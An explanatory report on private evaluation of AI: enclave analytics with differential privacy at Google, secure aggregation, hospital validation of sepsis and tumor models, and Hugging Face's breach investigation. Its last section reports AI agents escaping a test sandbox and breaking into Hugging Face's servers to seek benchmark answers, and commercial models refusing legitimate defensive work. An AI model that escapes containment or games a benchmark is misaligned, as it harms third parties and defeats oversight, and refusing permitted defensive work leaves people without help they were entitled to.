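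4. When a program asks for the decryption key, the key service checks the program's attestation and releases the key only if the policy allows that software.
5. Inside an enclave, Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight Google model, assigns the transcript to a topic such as "business meeting" or "note to self". The software clears the model's working state before the next upload.
6. Another program limits how much each upload can add to the totals, counts the topics and adds random noise. Google's analysts receive only the noisy histogram.

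An analyst can change the question that Gemma answers without changing the access policy. Even a question meant to single out one person would reveal little, because the system adds noise after the model has answered.

A phone could classify its own transcripts and upload only the topic. Cheu and colleagues object that the small models on phones would do this less well and that the work would slow the phone down. The first objection is weak for now, since Gemma 3 4B is itself small enough to run on a good phone, and Li and colleagues ran a model of the same size on theirs. The objection will become stronger if Google follows its plan to run models with more than 20 billion parameters on Nvidia H100 GPUs inside enclaves.

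### What epsilon means

The noise in the histogram provides differential privacy, which limits how much one contribution can change the published result. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of uploads that differ by a single upload, and let *M* be the procedure that produces the histogram. For every set *S* of possible results, differential privacy requires

P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(*M*(*D*′) in *S*) + δ

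The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for cases where it fails. Recorder's published example uses an ε of 1. Ignoring δ, this means one upload can make any result at most e (about 2.72) times as likely.

Suppose 10,000 phones each upload one transcript, and 1,200 of the transcripts are business meetings. One upload can change that count by at most 1. At an ε of 1, a standard method adds random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1 ÷ ε = 1. The noise is within 3 of zero about 95 percent of the time, so Google might see 1,202. Now suppose an analyst knows every transcript except Alice's and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that hers is a business meeting. The analyst knows the true count is 1,200 if hers is a business meeting and 1,199 if it isn't. Seeing 1,202 raises the analyst's confidence that Alice recorded a business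 meeting from 50 percent to 73 percent, and no result could raise it further.

An error of 3 is negligible in a count of 1,200 but larger than a count of 2. The analyst could average out most of the noise by running the same query a hundred times. To prevent this, the key service records how many times each upload has been used in a result and blocks further use once the upload reaches the limit in the access policy.

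If each upload could count towards four topics, each count would need four times as much noise, but setting the limit too low discards real data. The system therefore estimates a suitable limit from a random portion of the uploads, aiming for the 83rd percentile of the number of topics per upload. Cheu and colleagues show that this estimate needs noise too. Without it, an attacker could surround Alice's upload with 82 fake ones that contain one topic and 17 that contain two, and the 83rd percentile would be the number of topics in Alice's upload.

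Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as applying to each user, while the white paper says it applies to each upload. These descriptions agree only if each phone uploads once in the period the guarantee covers. If someone uploads ten times, the combined guarantee weakens to an ε of 10, and the factor of 2.72 rises to about 22,000.

If each phone added the noise itself instead, nobody would have to trust a server, but the results would be much less accurate. With 10,000 phones and an ε of 1, each phone would send the true answer to "was this a business meeting?" 73 percent of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. The estimated total would have a margin of error of about 190, compared with 3 when a server adds the noise once.

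Google has used both approaches to find new words for its Gboard keyboard. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that the older method, which added noise on the phone, took weeks and gave an ε of 10 per day against a server that looked at individual uploads. The enclave method gives an ε of about 1.1 per week and found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. Phone makers therefore have a strong reason to do this work in a datacenter.

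### Grading summaries without reading them

Topic counts show how people use Recorder, but not how well it works. Lagzdin and Ramage say the same system can run a judge model inside the enclave to rate the accuracy of on-device summaries. The phone would presumably have to upload each summary with its transcript, and Google would see only how many summaries received each rating. This is still a proposal in their account. They say topic counting runs in Recorder, but they list automatic rating among the things that faster chips will make possible, and they report no accuracy figures for summaries.

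In such a test, the judge's mistakes would matter far more than the noise. Suppose 300 of 10,000 summaries contain an invented fact, and the judge flags 60 percent of these but also 10 percent of the good ones. It will flag 180 bad summaries and 970 good ones, for a total of 1,150. Google would see a count within 3 of that total and would estimate an error rate of about 11.5 percent, when the true rate is 3 percent.

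Nobody can label a sample of these summaries to correct the judge, because the system is designed to keep people from reading the transcripts. Google could measure the judge's errors on recordings from volunteers, but people who let strangers read their recordings may record different things from everyone else. The judge would be more useful for comparing two versions of Recorder. If the number of flagged summaries rose from 1,150 to 1,400 after an update, something would have changed, even if Google did not know the true error rate.

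### Adding up encrypted reports

The Recorder system still decrypts each transcript inside an enclave, so a flaw in the enclave could expose it. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, May 2026) describes a method that never decrypts an individual phone's report. The method is for SafetyCore, an Android service that classifies content on the phone and provides the sensitive-content warnings in Google's messaging app.

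The method uses secure aggregation, which *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) defines as letting a server learn the sum of private inputs and nothing else. Suppose three phones want to report 1, 0 and 1. Each adds a secret key (57, 12 and 83) to its report, so the server receives 58, 12 and 84, which add up to 154. To recover the real total of 2, the server subtracts the sum of the keys, 152, and doesn't need any single key.

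A small committee of other phones provides that sum. Each reporting phone splits its key into two random parts, for instance 57 into 40 and 17, and sends one part to each of two committee phones. The first committee phone receives 40, 5 and 30 and reports 75. The second receives 17, 7 and 53 and reports 77. The server adds these to get 152, then subtracts that from 154 to get the total, 2. It could recover an individual report only if both committee phones gave it their parts of that report's key. Google's protocol uses a more elaborate form of encryption and adds differential privacy noise to the total. It also runs inside an enclave, so phones can check the server's code and an attacker would have to defeat two kinds of protection.

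Google's older protocols required phones to stay online through several rounds of messages, which limited the protocols' use. Now an ordinary phone sends only one message, but the committee has more work to do. Gascón and Raykova do not name their protocol, but it closely resembles Willow, a published design that both have worked to improve. According to *DisAgg* (2026), which proposes a rival method, Willow's committee needs two rounds of setup and two of decryption, and a separate committee has to verify the result.

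It is unclear whether SafetyCore already uses the method. Gascón and Raykova write that Google is using it to improve classifiers, but also that SafetyCore "will leverage" it. Google's help page *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* says that classification results "aren't shared with Google". Under the new method, Google would receive totals based on these results, though it still could not read any one phone's results, so the page may need rewording.

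Secure aggregation can measure anything that a phone can turn into a number. For example, Google could find out how often a classifier raises a warning on each type of phone, or whether an update doubled the number of warnings in one country. The method is more private than the Recorder system because the server never receives the content. But this also means the server cannot run a larger model to check the phone's results, as the Recorder system could, so the method can answer fewer questions.

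Gascón and Raykova say that engineers can use the method to measure the "true positive" rate of safety models. This term usually means the share of real threats that a model catches, so calculating it requires knowing how many the model missed. A classifier that issues 1,000 warnings, 800 of them correct, has a true positive rate of 100 percent if it missed no threats, but 9 percent if it missed 8,000. The warnings look the same in both cases, and a phone cannot report a threat that its classifier missed. Even the number of correct warnings would be hard to obtain, since someone who opens a picture despite a warning may still agree that it was sensitive. User reports would help, but they would cover only the threats that people notice and bother to report.

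Rare failures are also hard to detect. The noise will hide a fault that affects two phones, and dividing the results among thousands of phone models makes many counts small. Gboard's system drops any word whose count is below a threshold for the same reason. A developer who learns that 3 percent of summaries are wrong would normally read some of them to find out why, but differential privacy prevents that. With a system like Recorder's, the developer could ask narrower questions, such as whether the errors involve names or numbers, and then try to reproduce the fault with invented recordings. Each new question uses up part of a limited privacy allowance or requires new uploads.

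### When the phone is too small

Some features need a larger model than a phone can run. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run such models on its own servers. Willison (2024) explained that the phone sends a request to a server whose software it can verify, and that the design aims to hide the data even from Apple engineers repairing a fault. The security firm Trail of Bits noted in *PCC* (2024) that these servers must still process unencrypted data, because methods for computing on encrypted data could not handle models this large.

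Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, Recorder uses the system to summarize transcripts in more languages. For those summaries, the transcript leaves the phone in normal use, before any testing begins.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, including 15 on the public summary. They examined the overall design, the encrypted connections, the code of the server that receives requests and the relay that hides users' internet addresses. They did not examine the AMD enclave platform or the phone apps. They rated three of their 11 findings as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium findings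 could let an attacker overload the service. The third could let someone inside Google link a request to a user by comparing message times, though the large number of users makes this difficult.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that the system protects users well against a rogue employee but cannot protect them from Google itself. Google designs the chips and controls the service that decides which servers count as genuine, so it could authorize a modified server that copies users' data. The reviewers think no practical design can remove that power from whoever builds the hardware. They also had to take some claims on trust, including Google's statement that only three programs handle raw user data.

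The two companies also differ in how much they let outsiders check. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple has published source code for parts of its system, lets researchers run the server software in a virtual environment, and pays rewards for finding serious flaws. When NCC Group reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, only auditors to whom Google had given access to its internal systems could verify it, though Google said it would open more of it to inspection. Google's Recorder analytics system is more open, because Google has published all of its privacy-related code.

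Private testing of on-device AI therefore already depends on datacenters. Recorder's topic counts need a model on a server, and even SafetyCore's method needs a server to add up the encrypted reports. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces that some of the company's new AI features will run on Google Cloud. Outside evaluators can check that Recorder's published code protects the transcripts, but only Google can choose which questions to ask about them. Because the access policy does not specify the model's prompt, outsiders cannot use it to determine which question produced a particular histogram.

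## Hospitals testing AI on their own patients

Hospitals can test AI more freely than phone owners can, because they have both the records a model reads and the outcomes that show whether it was right. Patient privacy is one reason to run these evaluations on site. Another is that a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another where patients are sicker or staff order different tests. Extra computing power does not make up for testing a model on patients who differ from the hospital's own.

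### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, offers hospitals a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. According to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

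*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The study compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients from 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the hospitalizations. The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63, well below what Epic had reported.

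Epic and the researchers had partly measured different things. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The first version of Epic's tool also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert after the order is not much use.

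*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that when the first version was tested at other hospitals, AUCs ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital that had read only the most favorable of these studies could have installed a model that was useless for its own patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), this version trains on local patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. It had a higher AUC than the first version at all four, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65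 to 0.84. The table shows the results with the alarm threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Alarm score | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

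No single alarm setting suits all four hospitals. If Michigan used Emory's setting of 37, it would miss many of the patients it catches at 14. Even at 14, the model is far less helpful in Michigan than elsewhere. Out of 1,000 encounters in Michigan, about 41 involve sepsis, and the model catches 25 and raises false alarms for about 163 other patients. Out of 1,000 at MetroHealth, it catches 11 of 18 and raises about 40 false alarms.

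Wong and colleagues think the model is better at predicting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during a hospital stay. Large specialist centers like Michigan's see more of the second kind, in patients with more complicated illnesses. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. The study therefore left out 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the model is even less useful there than the table suggests.

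The figures may also overstate the second version's performance because its alerts were live during the test. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which the study counted as signs of infection when identifying sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, so this effect is unlikely to be large. The study did not test the model without local training, since all four health systems had trained it first. In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

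None of this testing needed a datacenter. The first version is little more than a weighted sum of a patient's measurements, and the second is a set of decision trees. Each health system analyzed its own records, and the researchers pooled only the results.

### Sending the model to the hospital

A researcher who wants to test dozens of models in dozens of hospitals cannot arrange each test by hand. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe a platform for this purpose. MLCommons, a nonprofit association that runs computing benchmarks, designed it. The method is called federated evaluation: the model travels to the data, and only scores come back. It works as follows:

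1. A committee of clinicians, researchers or regulators chooses a medical task, the rules for labeling cases and the measure of success. It publishes software containers that prepare the data and calculate the scores, together with an example model.
2. Each hospital runs the preparation container on its own records, which converts them to a common format and checks them for faults. The hospital's experts add the correct answers.
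3. Each developer packs its model into a container and shows that it runs on sample data.
4. The hospital downloads the model, reviews it and runs it on the prepared records. The computer can stay offline during this step.
5. The scoring container compares the model's answers with the experts' and writes the scores to a file.
6. Someone at the hospital inspects the file and decides whether to send it to the MedPerf server.

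The server stores the scores and a description of each dataset, but no patient data. To protect privacy, MedPerf relies on this inspection and on how little a score reveals, whereas Google's system for counting topics on phones adds noise. Agreements to share patient data often take several months to negotiate, and Karargyris and colleagues hope that standard terms will shorten this when only scores leave the hospital.

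The developer takes on more risk because every hospital receives a copy of the model. In 2023 the MedPerf team was still working on ways to protect models from copying. A model can also leak some of its training data, and MedPerf leaves that problem to the developer.

The largest trial of the method involved brain tumors. For *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) sent 41 models to 32 institutions on six continents, which held scans of 2,625 patients. Each model had to outline three regions of a tumor. The researchers compared its outline with an expert's using the Dice score:

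Dice score = 2 × overlap ÷ (size of expert's region + size of model's region)

If an expert marks 100 small cubes of tissue, the model marks 120, and both mark 88 of the same cubes, the score is (2 × 88) ÷ (100 + 120), or 0.8. Two experts who outline the same tumor typically score about 0.83. The best model's median score was above 0.9 at most institutions, but it did noticeably worse at some and failed badly on individual patients, including at hospitals that had supplied some of its training data.

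The hardware needs were modest. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one GPU, or about 75 seconds per patient for each model. At that rate, the whole test would have taken about 2,260 GPU-hours, an average of 70 per institution.

Getting the software to work took much more effort. Setup lasted several weeks, with the organizers diagnosing faults through log files, emails and video calls. Some hospitals' IT departments did not allow Docker, the usual container software, so the organizers had to convert every submission to another format. Five institutions could run only some of the models, in several cases because the older models were incompatible with their GPUs.

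### What the scores hide

A low score can mean that either the model or the expert drew the wrong outline. After the test, 16 of the institutions were able to share their scans of 1,201 patients. One of the organizers looked through them and found major errors in 125 of the experts' outlines, or 10.4 percent. Some outlines were empty, and 43 marked blood as growing tumor.

When Zenk and colleagues ranked the scans by how well a leading model agreed with the expert, the lowest fifth contained 54.4 percent of the faulty expert outlines. That is about 68 of the 240 scans in that fifth, so more than a quarter of the model's apparent failures were measured against a faulty outline. Leaving out the faulty cases did not change the overall results significantly, but it would matter to a hospital trying to find out why the model did badly on its patients.

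High scores may also be misleading. Many of the hospitals made their outlines by correcting drafts from earlier tumor models, which were trained on the same public collection of scans as many of the models under test. Experts tend to leave parts of a draft unchanged, which may help explain how a model can agree with the experts more than they agree with each other.

Zenk and colleagues could explain failures only where they could see the images. In the failures they examined, the best model had marked another disease as swelling around the tumor and missed a small growth separate from the main one. Some institutions returned only scores and a few facts about their data, which showed that a model had failed but often not why. At those institutions, someone on the hospital's staff has to examine the images to explain the failures.

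### Language models on hospital machines

A federated test requires the developer to hand over its model, which developers of closed language models will not do. For these models, Karargyris and colleagues propose a container that holds only a connection to the developer's service, so patient records are sent to the model. Providers of services such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI promise to comply with health privacy law. That may satisfy a hospital's lawyers, but the records are then protected by a contract instead of by staying at the hospital.

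A hospital needs little equipment to test an open-weight model on its own premises. For example, a test might have a 14-billion-parameter model summarize 1,000 patient records in 500 tokens each. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 7 GB, so an M5 Max laptop can generate at most about 88 tokens a second and needs at least 1.6 hours to write the summaries. The laptop also has to read the records and will run below its maximum speed, but it should finish overnight. If it draws 300 watts for 12 hours, the electricity costs less than a dollar at typical US prices.

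Checking the summaries is far more expensive. A doctor who spends ten minutes comparing each summary with the record will need 167 hours, which costs $25,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. A judge model running on the same laptop could reduce the doctor's work, but Dorner and colleagues proved that the reduction is at most half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges.

The hospital could check only 200 summaries for $5,000. If the doctor found invented facts in six of them, or 3 percent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 6 percent. The hospital could use this result to reject a terrible model, but not to choose between two good ones. Renting a datacenter would not reduce this cost, because the doctor's time accounts for nearly all of it.

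### National laboratories or local tests

If every hospital has to do this work itself, many will not do it. In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed shared laboratories that would test medical AI for everyone. They argued that plenty of guidance on testing already existed, but the country had no public mechanism for applying it. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, the alternatives they acknowledged were local, government or commercial laboratories, or better tools for developers to test their own products locally.

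The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose leaders had proposed the network, set out to build it. Its members include health systems, technology companies and advocacy groups. In 2024 its chief executive, Brian Anderson, expected about 30 laboratories to open that year and promised public report cards on the models, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* lists Duke, the Mayo Clinic and Stanford among the planned hosts.

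A good result in a laboratory at Duke does not show that a model will work in a rural hospital. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons: patients differ between places, measurement methods differ too, and both change over time. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) concludes that hospitals should replace the usual one-off test on outside data with repeated tests on their own data. The *Nature Medicine* version, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), objects that the outside test has become the last check before a model goes into use, because hardly anyone studies whether the model helps afterwards.

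The sepsis results support them. A national laboratory could have shown that Epic's second version was better than its first, but not that Michigan should set the alarm threshold at 14 and Emory at 37. It could still have screened models first, so that hospitals didn't spend time testing ones that fail on varied patients from across the country. The two proposals are compatible, and Nigam Shah of Stanford helped write both. CHAI's plan included monitoring models after hospitals had installed them.

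The political objection to the plan was about who would control it. In June 2024, Republican members of Congress wrote to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to ask about its role. They objected to the involvement of companies such as Google and Microsoft and warned against handing public functions to a body that did not guarantee small businesses a say. The venture capital firm a16z, which had an interest in the outcome because it invests in health startups, argued that established companies would use the laboratories to keep startups out of the market. The worry is reasonable, because a university hospital that develops AI would have been judging its competitors' products and seeing their intellectual property.

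Two federal officials, one of them from the FDA, left CHAI's board in July 2024. In October 2025, Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, the head of the FDA, accused CHAI of trying to act as a "quasi-regulatory" body. They wrote that its ties to the Biden administration made it incapable of giving impartial guidance, and that taxpayers would not fund assurance laboratories. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called CHAI a "cartel". Microsoft and Amazon left the group. Anderson denies that CHAI is a regulator or a gatekeeper.

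By then CHAI had already given up the laboratories. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare (*CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*) that the plan fell through around the start of 2025 because hospitals cared more about monitoring a model after buying it than about testing it beforehand. One of the best-funded hospitals in the country had told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. He now calls the laboratories a misstep. The network never opened, so nobody knows whether its evaluations would have favored large companies.

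A smaller service, which CHAI certified in 2025, has survived. In it, a company called BeeKeeperAI runs developers' heart-failure models on patient data from two medical schools, Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta, inside a secure computing environment. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* notes that the service cannot show how a model will perform on a particular hospital's own patients. In February 2026 CHAI asked its partner companies to stop describing themselves as certified. The American Heart Association is working on a laboratory for models that predict heart disease and related conditions, and other organizations sell certificates for good practice. Hospitals that want to know how a model performs on their own patients still have to test it themselves.

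### What limits small hospitals

Fewer than half of US hospitals test AI on their own patients' data. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61 percent had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44 percent had tested them for bias, or about 40 and 29 percent of all hospitals. The figures are self-reported and come from 2,425 hospitals' answers to an American Hospital Association survey, according to the University of Minnesota.

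Hospitals' use of predictive AI is growing, but no one has shown that their testing of it is growing as fast. The federal health technology office, ASTP (2025), reports that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66 percent the year before. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use it. Most hospitals that used predictive AI tested models for accuracy and bias and evaluated them after installation, but fewer did so for all or most of their models, so a hospital counted as testing its AI may still run several models it has never checked.

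In Nong and colleagues' survey, hospitals were more likely to test locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. This suggests that money and skilled staff matter most, though the survey cannot separate their effects. Computing power seems unlikely to be the main obstacle, since an ordinary computer can run a sepsis model and a single GPU can run 41 tumor models. Even with a frontier language model, the obstacle is access to the weights, not hardware.

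Among hospitals that use predictive models, 79 percent get them from the company that supplies their record software. A hospital can measure such a model's accuracy without seeing inside it, as Michigan did, using only the model's scores and the patients' outcomes. But it will struggle to find out why the model fails, and it depends on the vendor to fix the problem.

Small hospitals also have too few patients to test a model precisely. A hospital with 5,000 encounters a year and MetroHealth's overall sepsis rate of 2.2 percent would see 110 cases. If the model catches 66 of them, its true catch rate could be between about 51 and 69 percent. Testing for bias is harder still, because if 11 of the 110 patients are Hispanic, the margin of error for that group is almost 30 percentage points. More staff or a faster computer would not help. The hospital could collect cases for several years, but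 the vendor might replace the model in that time.

Hospitals could reduce this problem by pooling their results. If ten such hospitals ran the same test and shared only their counts, they would have 1,100 cases between them and a margin of error of about 3 points. They would then know how well the model works in small hospitals in general, but it could still fail on the patients of one of the ten, and that hospital's own 110 cases might be too few to show it.

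## Hugging Face's breach investigation on its own servers

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, moved its investigation of a break-in to its own servers because commercial AI services refused to do the work. Like many AI evaluations, the investigation required a model to read a long record of what AI agents had done.

### A log of 17,000 events

The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can attack computer systems. OpenAI had switched off the usual safety filters for the test. Between July 9 and 13, the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the benchmark's solutions, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on July 21. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding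 that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark.

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. The security team then had to make sense of a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions, most of which had failed. In its July 27 report, quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face wrote that reconstructing them by hand "was impractical".

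Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes what the team did:

1. It submitted material from the log to frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code.
2. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, and ran it on its own infrastructure.
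3. Agents using GLM-5.2 went through the whole log. They reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials (passwords and access keys) that the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face says this took hours, when such work usually takes days. It did not name the commercial models at first. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported from the later account that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

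### Why the filters blocked a defender

A request to decode malicious code looks much the same whether it comes from the victim or from an attacker. Anthropic had also strengthened Fable 5's protection against misuse in hacking when it re-released the model on June 30, nine days before the attack began. Earlier that month, the US government had used export controls to block the model's distribution after reports that users could get around its safeguards. The technology news site The Stack quotes Anthropic as saying it had "deliberately" set its classifiers to stop some requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic had therefore accepted that refusals like these would happen.

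Other defenders have run into the same problem. In the opening letter of The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, the writer says his team asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check the team's own open-source project for security flaws. One model stopped early, and the other tried to hand the work to a less capable model.

Hugging Face describes privacy as a second benefit of using GLM-5.2, because no attacker data or credentials left its environment. This can only be true of the work done on GLM-5.2, since the blocked requests had already reached commercial providers, though the team may have removed the credentials first. Privacy alone had not kept the team from trying those providers, but it still mattered. A stolen password can be used until its owner changes it, and the team needed the analysis to find out which passwords the intruders had touched.

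A provider can relax its filters for a customer it trusts, but it will still receive the customer's logs. A secure enclave could hide the logs from the provider, but a filter running inside the enclave could still block the request. Running a model on the customer's own machines solves both the refusal and privacy problems. It also avoids a conflict of interest that Hugging Face could not have foreseen, because on July 16 it did not know whose model had attacked it. If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's models for the investigation, it would have been sending the evidence to the company responsible.

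### The server it took

GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, so its weights take up roughly 750 GB at 8 bits per parameter. Fitting them into a laptop with 128 GB of memory would require compressing them to less than 1.4 bits per parameter, even with no memory set aside for the model's input.

Hugging Face ran a 4-bit version made by Nvidia, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). At four bits per parameter, the model would take up 377 GB, but the package listed in Nvidia's *zai-org GLM-5.2* is 433 GB, partly because Nvidia left some layers at higher precision. The compression seems to have done little harm. Nvidia (2026) found that the 4-bit and 8-bit versions scored less than one point apart on each of five benchmarks, though none involved reading attack logs.

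Hugging Face has not said which machines it used, but current setup guides give a good idea. vLLM's *GLM 5.2* recommends the 8-bit version, which fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. Phala's *Running GLM-5.2 1M Context on a Single 8×H200 Node* (2026) puts that version's weights at 755 GB. Nvidia's *GLM-5.2* runs the 4-bit version on four of the newer B200 GPUs, while Nvidia's sample command for that version uses eight. The table estimates each option's rental cost from the list prices of Spheron, a GPU rental company, assuming four B200s cost half as much as eight.

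| Version | Weights | GPUs | Total GPU memory | Estimated rent per hour | Estimated rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 755 GB | Eight H200 | 1,128 GB | $38 | $920 |
| 4-bit | 433 GB | Four B200 | 768 GB | $41 | $976 |
| 4-bit | 433 GB | Eight B200 | 1,536 GB | $81 | $1,953 |

Hugging Face says the analysis took hours, which is plausible on such a server. If the model wrote 500 tokens about each of the 17,600 actions, it would write 8.8 million tokens. Finishing in eight hours would require about 300 tokens a second, which the server should reach by processing a few dozen requests at once.

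A day or two of server time would cost little compared with a serious breach, but keeping a server on standby would cost roughly $350,000 a year with either of the two cheaper options. A smaller company could test the model in advance and rent a server only after an attack, if one was available. But the cloud operator could read the logs on a rented server without an enclave, so the company would get around the refusals without gaining full privacy.

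In a comment on Hugging Face's disclosure, a reader raised the problem of cost and asked whether a model with 27 billion parameters would be good enough for companies without a large server. Another replied that GLM-5.2 itself runs on four of Nvidia's small Spark computers. Neither gave test results. The largest open models also need more and more hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at 4 bits per parameter it needs about 1,400 GB of memory, more than eight H200s have.

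### How far the case generalizes

The account of the investigation comes almost entirely from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had begun reconstructing the attack with open models before the two companies made contact, but not how long the work took. Two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the incident in August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the analysis focuses on how the agents worked together, so it provides little evidence of how well GLM-5.2 read the log.

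Hugging Face does not report how many mistakes GLM-5.2 made, and "days" is its own estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken. The team could check the model's reconstruction against the company's system logs, which makes a large error less likely. But the log gave clearer evidence of the intruders' actions than of their identity. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), chief executive Clem Delangue said he believed the company had stopped the attack before the humans who started it got involved. The next day, OpenAI announced that the attack had come out of its own test.

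Few organizations could have switched models as quickly as Hugging Face, whose staff work with open models every day. A hospital's security team, for example, may never have installed one. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia recommends that investigators learn to use local models for privacy, lower costs on large amounts of data and freedom from content limits. She teaches a course on the subject, so she stands to gain from this advice, but she does not recommend using only local models.

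Hugging Face also gave up some capability by using GLM-5.2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had evaluated the model a week before the breach became public. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, compared with 38 percent for Opus 4.8 and 57 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as a match for Fable 5, which is hard to reconcile with these results. GLM-5.2 was still the better choice for Hugging Face because it did work that a stronger model refused to do.

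That reasoning holds when the model is a tool. Someone who tests agents on hacking tasks must also read logs full of attack commands, and a hosted judge model may refuse to score them, in which case an open-weight judge could replace it. The model under test can't be replaced, however, and refusals will make it look less capable than it is. CAISI avoided this by getting versions of Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 with their outer safety filters disabled. It ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers it rented instead of using Z.ai's service.

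### Vetted access for defenders

Model companies can reduce wrongful refusals by checking who their customers are. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program gives approved security teams access to its models for defensive work. OpenAI added Hugging Face to the program after the breach, and in July it was inviting other defenders to apply. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic was adjusting how often its filters block harmless requests.

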